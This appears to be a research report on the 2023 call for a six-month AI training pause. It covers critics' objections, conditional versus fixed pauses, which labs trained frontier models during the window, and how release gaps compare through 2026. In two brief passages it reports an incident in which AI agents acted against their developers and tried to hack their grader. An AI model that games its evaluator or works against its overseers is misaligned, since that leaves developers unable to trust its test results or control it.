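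FLI asked for a pause that included all key actors because the labs would keep their relative positions if they all stopped. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, was a prominent signatory of the letter, but no Chinese lab joined. People already disagreed in 2023 about whether China ever would. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one person objected that the fear of work moving elsewhere assumes international arms control is impossible. Another asked in reply whether a nuclear moratorium was possible either, given that leaders in the United States, Israel, China and Russia all described AI as a technology they must have.

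That question is still open. Amodei argues that companies in democratic countries could coordinate their pace without giving up the United States' lead. Huamani notes that Amodei singled out China's cooperation as difficult. Without it, these countries can slow down by at most the length of that lead. A longer delay would require China's agreement and some way to check it.

### Present harms and useful research

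*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute on 31 March 2023 in reply to the letter, argues that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present, and come from what people and companies do with automated systems. It wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the group's 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, is among the research that FLI cites in the letter's first footnote. *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023) describes the group's main complaint as the letter's focus on hypothetical future threats. Margaret Mitchell, a member of the group, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

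The AI Now Institute's *Large Scale AI Models* similarly argues that both the hype and the fear around large models distract from problems that get worse with scale, such as discrimination, weak privacy and security, environmental damage, and the control a few large companies have over the technology.

FLI replied that nobody has to choose between the two sets of concerns and listed its own work on present harms, including support for the EU's AI Act and for US Federal Trade Commission action against misleading claims about AI. Many of the letter's signatories shared the critics' concerns. Those who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec mentioned misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Winfield was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for content moderators in Kenya. FLI began its policy brief with misinformation and discrimination, and recommended audits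 and legal liability, both forms of the transparency and accountability that the critics wanted. None of its seven recommendations dealt with labour practices.

The objection does hold against the pause itself. Stopping the training of larger models would not have changed how companies used GPT-4, what they paid the people who label data, or whether a chatbot gave biased answers. It could at most have prevented these problems from growing with the next model. A critic could reasonably have supported FLI's list of governance measures while opposing the pause.

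The Hugging Face break-in was an actual case of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, which makes that danger harder to dismiss as hypothetical. But the damage was small, so the incident doesn't show that this danger deserves more attention than the harms the critics described.

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng thought a pause would hold up useful research. FLI had exempted most research, and people could have gone on using GPT-4 in medicine, teaching or programming. The pause would have stopped the training of more capable general models, delaying whatever good those models do. Such a delay can be serious. Amodei, who supports slowing down now, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

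Even some signatories were uneasy about stopping research. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wanted strong regulation of industry that did not inhibit research. Phillip Isola of MIT would have been more comfortable if AI development were happening only in a research setting, but admitted that research and industry are hard to separate. FLI's threshold applied to both, because it depended on how powerful a model was and not on who would use it. It would have stopped a university project above GPT-4's level but allowed a company to release any number of products below it.

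### A date or a danger test?

Several critics of the letter proposed conditional pauses, in which a developer stops only when its model shows a dangerous ability and resumes only after dealing with the danger. The Planned Obsolescence post called for labs to commit to an outside audit for dangerous capabilities with every new generation of model.

Alaga and Schuett worked out such a scheme in five steps:

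1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Developers resume once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

The pause would apply every time a model failed. The developer would stop training and fine-tuning that model, keep it off the market, restrict access to similar models already in use and publish no related research, whereas FLI asked labs only to stop training. Alaga and Schuett suggest four ways to run the scheme, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal requirement. They also cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

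The evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested versions of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's Claude and Claude 2, and concluded that they did not have the dangerous capabilities it was looking for. On those results, a conditional rule would have let every lab continue in 2023, while FLI's rule would have stopped any lab from training a system more powerful than GPT-4.

A conditional rule makes a lab wait only after a dangerous model, for as long as the safety work takes. For example, a lab might train five models in a row, of which only the fourth is dangerous and needs 18 months of safety work. Waiting six months after every model would take 30 months in total and still give the fourth a year too little. Under a conditional rule, the lab would wait 18 months, all of them after the fourth model. A one-off six-month pause would give the dangerous model six months only if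 it happened to be the one the lab was about to train.

That calculation assumes the test works. If q is the chance that the test misses the dangerous model, the conditional rule gives it on average

18 × (1 − q)

months of safety work. This beats the fixed six months as long as q is below two-thirds. But the average hides the bad case, in which the test fails and the lab carries on without any delay. A fixed wait gives the dangerous model six months whether or not anybody has noticed the danger.

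A fixed interval is therefore most useful where tests are poor or missing, as they were in 2023 for several of the abilities people feared. It is also harder to cheat than a test, because no model can change the date. A company can choose an easy test or prepare its model for a particular one, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack their grader. Inspectors also have a simpler job, since they only need to find out whether training is going on, not agree on how dangerous a model is.

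A calendar rule also takes effect earlier than a rule based on test results. A lab has to train a model before it can test it fully, and by then someone could steal it. Testing during training narrows this gap, but the model still has to develop a dangerous ability before a test can detect it.

Conditional rules are easier to agree to because nobody has to stop anything when they sign. Most people can accept that a lab should not continue with a model it knows to be very dangerous. But a lab can also easily sign and then argue for a threshold it never expects to reach. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing dangerous models, and they leave open where the line should be. FLI had much the same difficulty with its threshold of "more powerful than GPT-4".

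Ending a conditional pause is simpler in principle, because the developer resumes when the safeguards are good enough. That answers Altman's question about what labs would do after six months. But nobody can say in advance how long the pause will last, so a company would find it hard to plan and would have a strong reason to declare the problem solved.

The two rules can also work together. A minimum wait gives testers time to look for unexpected dangers, and a safety condition prevents the lab from resuming just because the time is up. FLI's brief comes close to this when it describes a pause of at least six months that lasts until protocols are in place. The Planned Obsolescence post describes an ideal in which labs would have paused after GPT-4 to reflect and test, made models slightly bigger, and then paused again, repeatedly. This is closer to a standing interval between models than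 anything in FLI's letter. Neither the post nor Amodei's plan specifies a number of months. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

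## What did the labs do in the six months after the letter?

Google was almost certainly training Gemini Ultra, a model more powerful than GPT-4, for at least part of the period between 22 March and 22 September 2023. OpenAI was not training GPT-5, so it came close to doing what the Future of Life Institute had asked, though for its own reasons. Anthropic, Inflection, xAI and Meta were still trying to match GPT-4, and there is no good evidence that any of them trained a more powerful model in those months.

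### OpenAI

On 13 April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and on 16 May he told the Senate that it had no plans to do so in the next six months. That period ran to 16 November, eight weeks past the end of FLI's six-month window. On 7 June he told a conference in Delhi that the company was still working on the ideas it needed and was "nowhere close to the start", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI not training GPT-5 for now, will take a lot of time* (2023).

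Altman made his May statement under oath, which makes it better evidence than the guess from chip sales that had given some people reason to doubt him. In February, analysts at Morgan Stanley had used Nvidia's sales figures to argue that GPT-5 was already in training (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023).

OpenAI therefore probably met FLI's main demand, at least if "more powerful than GPT-4" means trained with more compute. It also told the public that it was not training a successor, although outsiders could not check this. But Altman described a plan, which OpenAI could have changed at any time. He also told the senators that OpenAI saw no danger that would stop it from training the next model.

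Altman gave other explanations for the delay. In April he said the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). He also told the Senate that OpenAI was so short of chips that "the less people use our products, the better" (Hendrix's transcript). He was explaining why OpenAI did not try to maximise engagement, but the shortage would also have made it hard to spare tens of thousands of chips for a new training run. None of these reasons depended on the letter, and when FLI published it, OpenAI had already gone about seven months without starting GPT-5.

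Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter and sat next to Altman at the hearing, was still puzzled in October, when he recalled Altman's statement in *What if GPT-5 didn't meet expectations?* and asked "Why not?"

### What OpenAI trained instead

Altman's denials covered only GPT-5. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI began training another model, codenamed Arrakis, which was meant to be as capable as GPT-4 but cheaper to run. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* reports that the team soon found that it performed too poorly and spent a month trying to fix it before OpenAI's leaders cancelled the project. The Information, which broke the story, says the cancellation came in mid-2023. It adds that OpenAI was finishing a $10 billion deal with Microsoft at the time, and that success would have helped show Microsoft how quickly OpenAI could produce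 one large model after another.

Arrakis was probably allowed under FLI's terms, since a model that equals GPT-4 is not more powerful than GPT-4. But OpenAI could not have known in advance exactly how capable it would be. A less reliable source, an anonymous leaker quoted by The Decoder, said Arrakis would make fewer factual errors than GPT-4, produce video and act on its own. If Arrakis had achieved this, OpenAI would have trained a more powerful model midway through the six months without working on GPT-5.

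GPT-4 Turbo is a harder case. OpenAI introduced it on 6 November as the next generation of GPT-4 and called it "more capable". Turbo's knowledge cutoff was April 2023, whereas Altman had told the Senate that GPT-4's was in 2021, so OpenAI must have done some of Turbo's training in or after April. The launch came only about six weeks after the six months ended, so at least part of that training probably took place during them.

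Whether training GPT-4 Turbo would have broken the pause depends on whether "more powerful" refers to capability or compute. If it refers to capability, Turbo probably would have, since OpenAI described it as more capable than GPT-4. If it refers to compute, the answer depends on whether OpenAI built Turbo from scratch or continued training an existing model, which it has not disclosed. Epoch AI estimates that Turbo took 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, almost the same as GPT-4, but it inferred that number from test scores, so the estimate is too imprecise to show which run was larger. OpenAI could also have argued that it was improving an existing system, as FLI had encouraged labs to do.

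OpenAI also continued preparing for GPT-5. Altman's "new ideas" were research, which FLI had exempted from its proposed pause. Research is a large part of building a model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that research and development staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A lab can do much of that work before the main training run starts, so OpenAI could prepare for its next model without breaking FLI's pause.

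### Google

Google announced on 10 May that it was training its next main model, Gemini. Ghahramani (2023) wrote in *Introducing PaLM 2* that Gemini, while "still in training", could already handle text and images together in ways no earlier model had. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told its developer conference the same day that it was early but the results were impressive (AIwire, 2023). Staff would not tell AIwire whether Google was training Gemini on its newest chips.

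Gemini came in several sizes, and Google did not specify which was in training in May. The largest, Gemini Ultra, matters most for the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed Ultra and GPT-4 as the two largest models in its data. Google never published a figure, but its technical report (excerpted online as *Training Infrastructure*) described Ultra as a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2, Google's previous flagship.

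On 28 August, SemiAnalysis predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute fivefold by the end of the year. That would be about 10^26 FLOP, twice what Epoch AI later estimated for Gemini Ultra.

Google has not published Ultra's training dates, but they are possible to narrow down. Google announced the finished model, with test results, on 6 December, 75 days after the window closed. To start after 22 September and finish by then, it would have needed a speed of

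5.0 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 75 days ≈ 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second

Google trained Ultra on its TPUv4 chips, which each peak at 2.75 × 10^14 operations a second. At half that speed, the run would have occupied about 56,000 chips for all 75 days and left no time to test the model. If Ultra took 100 days, about as long as GPT-4, Google must have started by 28 August. Google is also unlikely to have finished Ultra before the letter, since Pichai was still describing Gemini as at an early stage in May. The smaller Gemini Pro took only weeks to train and used a fraction of Ultra's resources, according to DatacenterDynamics, so it may have been the model in training on 10 May. Even then, at least part of Ultra's run almost certainly fell inside the window.

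If "more powerful" means more capable, it is much less clear that Ultra was more powerful than GPT-4. Google's headline result for Ultra on the MMLU test was 90.0%, but Ultra worked through each question many times to reach that score, and GPT-4 scored 87.3% with the same method. When both models answered once after seeing five examples, Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Google had probably used more than twice GPT-4's compute to build a model of roughly equal ability, at least on text.

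The pause would therefore have interrupted Google's main project, while OpenAI had no GPT-5 run to stop. The Planned Obsolescence post had suggested that the request might bind only OpenAI, but a compute limit would probably have affected Google most. If Ultra trained at a steady pace for 100 days, it would have passed GPT-4's estimated compute on about day 42. Google would have had to stop there, which would have prolonged OpenAI's lead. Google could have stopped without losing its work, because a run across that many chips has to be able to restart from saved copies after frequent hardware failures.

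### Anthropic, Inflection, xAI and Meta

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023. It scored 78.5% on MMLU, clearly below GPT-4's score, and it is not among the 33 models that Epoch AI estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Anthropic has not published the model's training dates, but its training data ran into early 2023, so some of the training may have taken place in the six months after the letter.

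Anthropic also planned a larger model, "Claude-Next", which it described in a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023. The model would be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. Anthropic expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months and to use on the order of 10^25 FLOP, about half the estimate for GPT-4. Under FLI's two main readings of "more powerful than GPT-4", the pause would have covered Claude-Next if power meant capability, but not if it meant training compute.

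Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained Claude-Next during the window. Its next large model, Claude 3 Opus, came out in March 2024 and was trained on data up to August 2023, so Anthropic could have started training it in September. Epoch AI estimates, again from test scores, that Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, slightly less than GPT-4.

Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2, announced on 22 November, took about 10^25 FLOP to train on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second at ordinary precision. At 40% of that rate, the run would have lasted 58 days and, counting back from the announcement, started near the end of the six months. The run could have been shorter, because Inflection used a faster, lower-precision format. It used less compute than the estimate for GPT-4.

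xAI had barely begun. When it announced its first model, Grok, in early November, it said the model had had two months of training. Grok scored 73% on MMLU. That training probably started before 22 September, but FLI had never asked labs to stop work on models at that level.

Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, so it carried on through almost four months of the window. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, which gives

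6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

or about 4% of GPT-4's estimate. The pause would not have touched it. The same was true of Falcon-180B, which a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023. Rahman and colleagues put it at about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and note that, by April 2024, nobody had released a larger model for download.

Labs trained many models at these lower levels. Rahman and colleagues counted 42 models above 10^23 FLOP published in 2023, up from 21 in 2022. These counts go by publication date, so some of the training took place before the letter. Still, even if every lab had followed FLI's call, the number of large models would have kept rising quickly.

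| Developer | Model | Training dates | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Would the pause have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Not started | None | No run to stop |
| OpenAI | Arrakis | Spring to mid-2023 | Unknown | Probably not; meant to equal GPT-4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | Partly in or after April 2023 (inferred) | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes on capability; unclear on compute |
| Google | Gemini Ultra | Unknown; at least partly in the window (inferred) | 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes on compute; doubtful on capability |
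| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Unknown; released July 2023 | Unknown | No on capability; probably not on compute |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Unknown; August 2023 or later for at least part | 1.6 × 10^25 | Unclear, and may not have started |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | Unknown; finished by November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| xAI | Grok-1 | About September to October 2023 (inferred) | Unknown | No on capability |
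| Meta | Llama 2 | January to July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | No |

The table includes only models that companies announced or journalists uncovered. A lab could have trained a large model, disliked it and kept quiet, as OpenAI presumably meant to do with Arrakis.

### The White House commitments

By 22 September, companies had made three sets of promises that partly overlapped with the shared safety protocols the Future of Life Institute wanted, but the protocols themselves did not exist.

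On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined on 12 September. They promised to have employees and outsiders try to make new models misbehave before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased models from theft. They also promised to report publicly what their models could and could not do, and to develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images.

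The watermarking promise matches one of the seven governance measures in FLI's letter fairly well, although it didn't cover text. The outside testing partly provides the auditing FLI wanted. But the companies chose their own testers and set no standard that a model had to meet, so a company could have found a serious problem in testing, released the model anyway and still kept its promise. The commitments created no regulator, no legal liability and no tracking of large computing clusters.

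The promises about particular models also applied only to models more powerful overall than those already on the market, including GPT-4. The White House's threshold was almost the same as FLI's and just as undefined, but a company could keep training a model above it and had to test the model before release.

OpenAI was already doing some of what the letter asked for. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, written evidence dated 22 June, Altman (2023) said that GPT-4 had been tested before its release, partly by outside experts. He thought it important that independent experts validate OpenAI's approach to safety and that their assessments inform its decisions "at least in part". FLI had asked for outside experts to oversee the safety protocols, which would have given them much more authority.

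### The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic's scaling policy

On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to identify good safety practices, support research and share information with governments. This was the closest the labs came to FLI's request that they work on protocols jointly. It also gave competitors a place to discuss safety, which any later agreement to slow down would have required. But the Forum had published no protocols by the end of the six months. In October it appointed its first executive director and announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. Meta, Inflection and xAI were not founding members, and independent experts had no formal say in the Forum's decisions.

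Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, three days before the six months ended. It resembles the proposed pause more than anything else the companies produced in that time. The policy sorts models into safety levels, based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. As a model becomes more dangerous, Anthropic must meet stricter rules on security and release. If a model reaches a level for which the company isn't ready, Anthropic has to stop training more powerful ones until it is. The policy follows FLI's principle that confidence should grow with a system's potential effects. It is also the kind of conditional pause that Altman had told the senators he preferred to one of fixed length.

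The policy also has a calendar rule, but it applies to testing. Anthropic promised to check for dangerous abilities with each fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that also counts better methods), and at least every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from post-training and new tools, which a threshold based on compute alone can miss.

However, Anthropic wrote the policy for itself and could change it with its board's approval. No outside body could decide that a model had reached the next level. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at a level that required no halt, so the policy did not interrupt any training in 2023. OpenAI published a first version of its framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Each company set its own danger levels and tests, whereas FLI had asked for shared protocols across the labs.

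## How do later gaps between frontier models compare with six months?

Since GPT-4, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have usually taken about a year or more between major versions, and have released better models every few months in between. A rule requiring at least six months between generations would therefore have delayed almost no releases if only major versions counted as new generations, but almost all of them if the interim models counted too.

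### Major versions

The simplest way to number model generations is by the developers' own version numbers. Most of the dates below come from the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare models.

| Developer | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 28.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About 13 |
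| Anthropic | Claude (14 March 2023) | Claude 2 (11 July 2023) | 3.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 3 (4 March 2024) | 7.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | Claude 4 (22 May 2025) | 14.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026) | 12.6 |
| Google | PaLM 2 (10 May 2023) | Gemini 1.0 (6 December 2023) | 6.9 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 2.0 (11 December 2024) | 12.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 3 (18 November 2025) | 11.2 |
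| Google | Gemini 3 | Gemini 4 (autumn 2026) | About 9 to 12.5 |

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) dates GPT-6 Astra to September. Gemini 4 was out by early December but is not in Epoch AI's data, which run to mid-August 2026.

Only Claude 2 came less than six months after its predecessor. Under a six-month rule, Anthropic would have had to hold it for about two more months, until 14 September 2023. If the rule applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, the threshold FLI proposed, it would not have delayed Claude 2, which was weaker.

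Version numbers are marketing choices, though. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra "our new frontier model", although 6.2 looks like the number of an update. If a law had required six months between major versions, a company could have avoided it by giving a major new model a minor version number.

### Every more capable release

The alternative is to count a new generation whenever a developer releases a better model. Epoch AI's index allows this by scoring models on a single scale of the kind Ho and colleagues developed, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The next table lists each release that beat its developer's previous best by at least one point, with the months since the one before.

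| OpenAI | Gap | Anthropic | Gap | Google | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | – | Claude, 14 Mar 2023 | – | PaLM 2, 10 May 2023 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 9 Apr 2024 | 12.9 | Claude 2, 11 Jul 2023 | 3.9 | Gemini 1.0 Pro, 6 Dec 2023 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 1.1 | Claude 3 Opus, 4 Mar 2024 | 7.8 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14 May 2024 | 5.3 |
| o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | 4.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun 2024 | 3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (update), 24 Sep 2024 | 4.4 |
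| o1, 17 Dec 2024 | 3.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (update), 22 Oct 2024 | 4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 Dec 2024 | 2.6 |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 3.9 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | 4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 21 Jan 2025 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 3.7 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 2.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 Mar 2025 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 | 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (update), 5 Jun 2025 | 2.2 |
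| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | 1.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | 1.8 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 | 0.9 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | 1.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | 1.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 2.4 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 Aug 2026 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 | 4.3–5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 3.7 | Gemini 4, autumn 2026 | Under 4 |
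| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 | 1.6–2.5 | Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | 0.4 | | |
| | | Claude Fable 5.2, by 17 Nov 2026 | Up to 5.3 | | |

The table leaves out Claude Instant, a small model that scored slightly above Claude 2, probably by chance. Epoch AI's data have no scores for the first Claude or for the models from GPT-6 Astra onwards, so their places in the table are based on other information. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives GPT-6.2's release date. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with Claude Fable 5.2 that day, so Fable 5.2 was already out. Most scores are uncertain by a couple of points either way, so some of the smaller steps may not be real.

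Of the 36 gaps, 33 are shorter than six months, and the three exceptions all began in 2023. A six-month rule would have delayed Anthropic in 2023 and all three developers in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Google came closest to meeting this rule. It would have had to delay Gemini 3 Pro by 17 days and Gemini 3.7 Flash by six.

OpenAI would have had to change its release schedule much more. Suppose it had trained its models exactly as it did but, after the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, could release a better one only every six months. It would have released o1-preview in October 2024, o1 in April 2025, GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. Counting GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, that makes seven releases instead of 13. The public would have waited almost four months longer for o1 and would never have seen o3, because GPT-5 was ready by the next release date.

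The jumps would also have been larger. In this example, each scored release after GPT-4 Turbo is six to nine points better than the last, while OpenAI's actual jumps since the start of 2025 have been about one to five points. People who want society to adapt gradually might prefer the smaller jumps, even though they come more often.

### New training runs

FLI's request concerned training, so a third way to count generations is by pretraining run. This can give a very different answer from counting by capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its o3, which came out 11 months later. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A rule about pretraining might have treated them as one generation.

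GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a new generation in pretraining but not in capability. It scored five points lower on Epoch AI's index than o1, which had been out for two months.

Developers seldom disclose when they start or finish a training run, but on 28 May 2024 OpenAI mentioned, while announcing a new safety committee, that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. The announcement came eight months after FLI's pause would have ended and about 21 months after OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training run.

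But OpenAI had released GPT-4o two weeks before the announcement. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and a model's parameters depend on the tokens it learned from, so OpenAI had probably pretrained it from scratch. If GPT-4o counts as a generation, the six months would start when its training ended, a date OpenAI hasn't disclosed, and the new run might have begun before they were over. OpenAI also never named the model it was training in May 2024, though GPT-4.5, released nine months later, is a plausible candidate.

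By 2026 OpenAI's runs seem to have come much closer together. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum user guesses that five to six months separated "Spud", a model that OpenAI pretrained around March 2026, from the one behind GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. If the five to six months ran from the end of one run to the end of the next, OpenAI waited

(5 to 6) − (3 to 4) = 1 to 3 months

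between them, and a six-month interval would have delayed the second run by another three to five. The runs may also have overlapped, in which case there was no wait at all. This is guesswork from public remarks and the labels on a chart, but it suggests that the rule would have affected OpenAI's pretraining in 2026, when it would probably have made little difference in 2023.

Rules about pretraining could still miss the most important progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A lab could then get there without starting another pretraining run, so an interval between runs would not delay it.

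### What six months covered in 2023 and in 2026

In Epoch AI's data, no model released during FLI's six-month window scored higher than GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus was the first to do so, almost a year after GPT-4's release, and by only 0.3 points. In the same six months of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The record score had risen by about four points by June.

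Trend lines give a fairer comparison than single releases. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and another to the reasoning models that began with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second rises 14. Six months of progress therefore came to about 3 points in 2023 and about 7 in 2026.

Other measures changed by different amounts. METR's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. METR's original study found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI reports that this growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time to about five months. Epoch AI found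 no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because labs had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task.

| Measure | Rate changed | Six months before | Six months after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML V2 index | No change found | – | – | None |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | About 1.8 times longer | About 2.3 times longer | 1.4 times |
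| Epoch Capabilities Index | September 2024 | 3 points | 7 points | 2.3 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | Fell 0.011 | Fell 0.078 | 7.1 times |

The last row comes from figures that OpenAI's chief scientist published in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in pretraining is the key to understanding progress in AI. OpenAI measured how well its models, before post-training, predict a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the correct one. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms:

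L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where N is the number of tokens. Turning this around, e^(−L) is the probability that the model typically gives to the right token (a geometric average). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which work out at 37% and 40%. A later model, at about 0.76 or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

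*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, the improvement OpenAI now makes in six months would have taken three and a half years.

AI as a whole is not necessarily advancing seven times as fast, because OpenAI had made very little progress in pretraining for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. The user gw thinks the sudden improvement is mostly OpenAI catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and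 its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming together at once.

If gw is right, an average over the whole period is more informative than either line. From GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026, the loss fell by

0.15 ÷ 3.7 years ≈ 0.041 a year

or about 0.02 every six months. That is twice the early rate and a quarter of the recent one. But if OpenAI keeps up its recent pace in 2027, catching up will no longer explain it. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining could conceivably come that soon.

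The measurement is also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact unlikely, but reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change in tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokens tend to contain more text, which makes each one harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, which would hide some of the progress made in 2024 and make the later acceleration look too sharp.

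Epoch AI's index shows no second acceleration in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on the trend line in June, and no model had scored higher by mid-August, although the trend line had risen about two more points. But the data end before GPT-6 Astra, so they leave out OpenAI's best-pretrained models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

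Developers can also make different amounts of progress in the same six months. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the index down by lab and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both labs got the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, raises the possibility of a lasting change and estimates that with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months.

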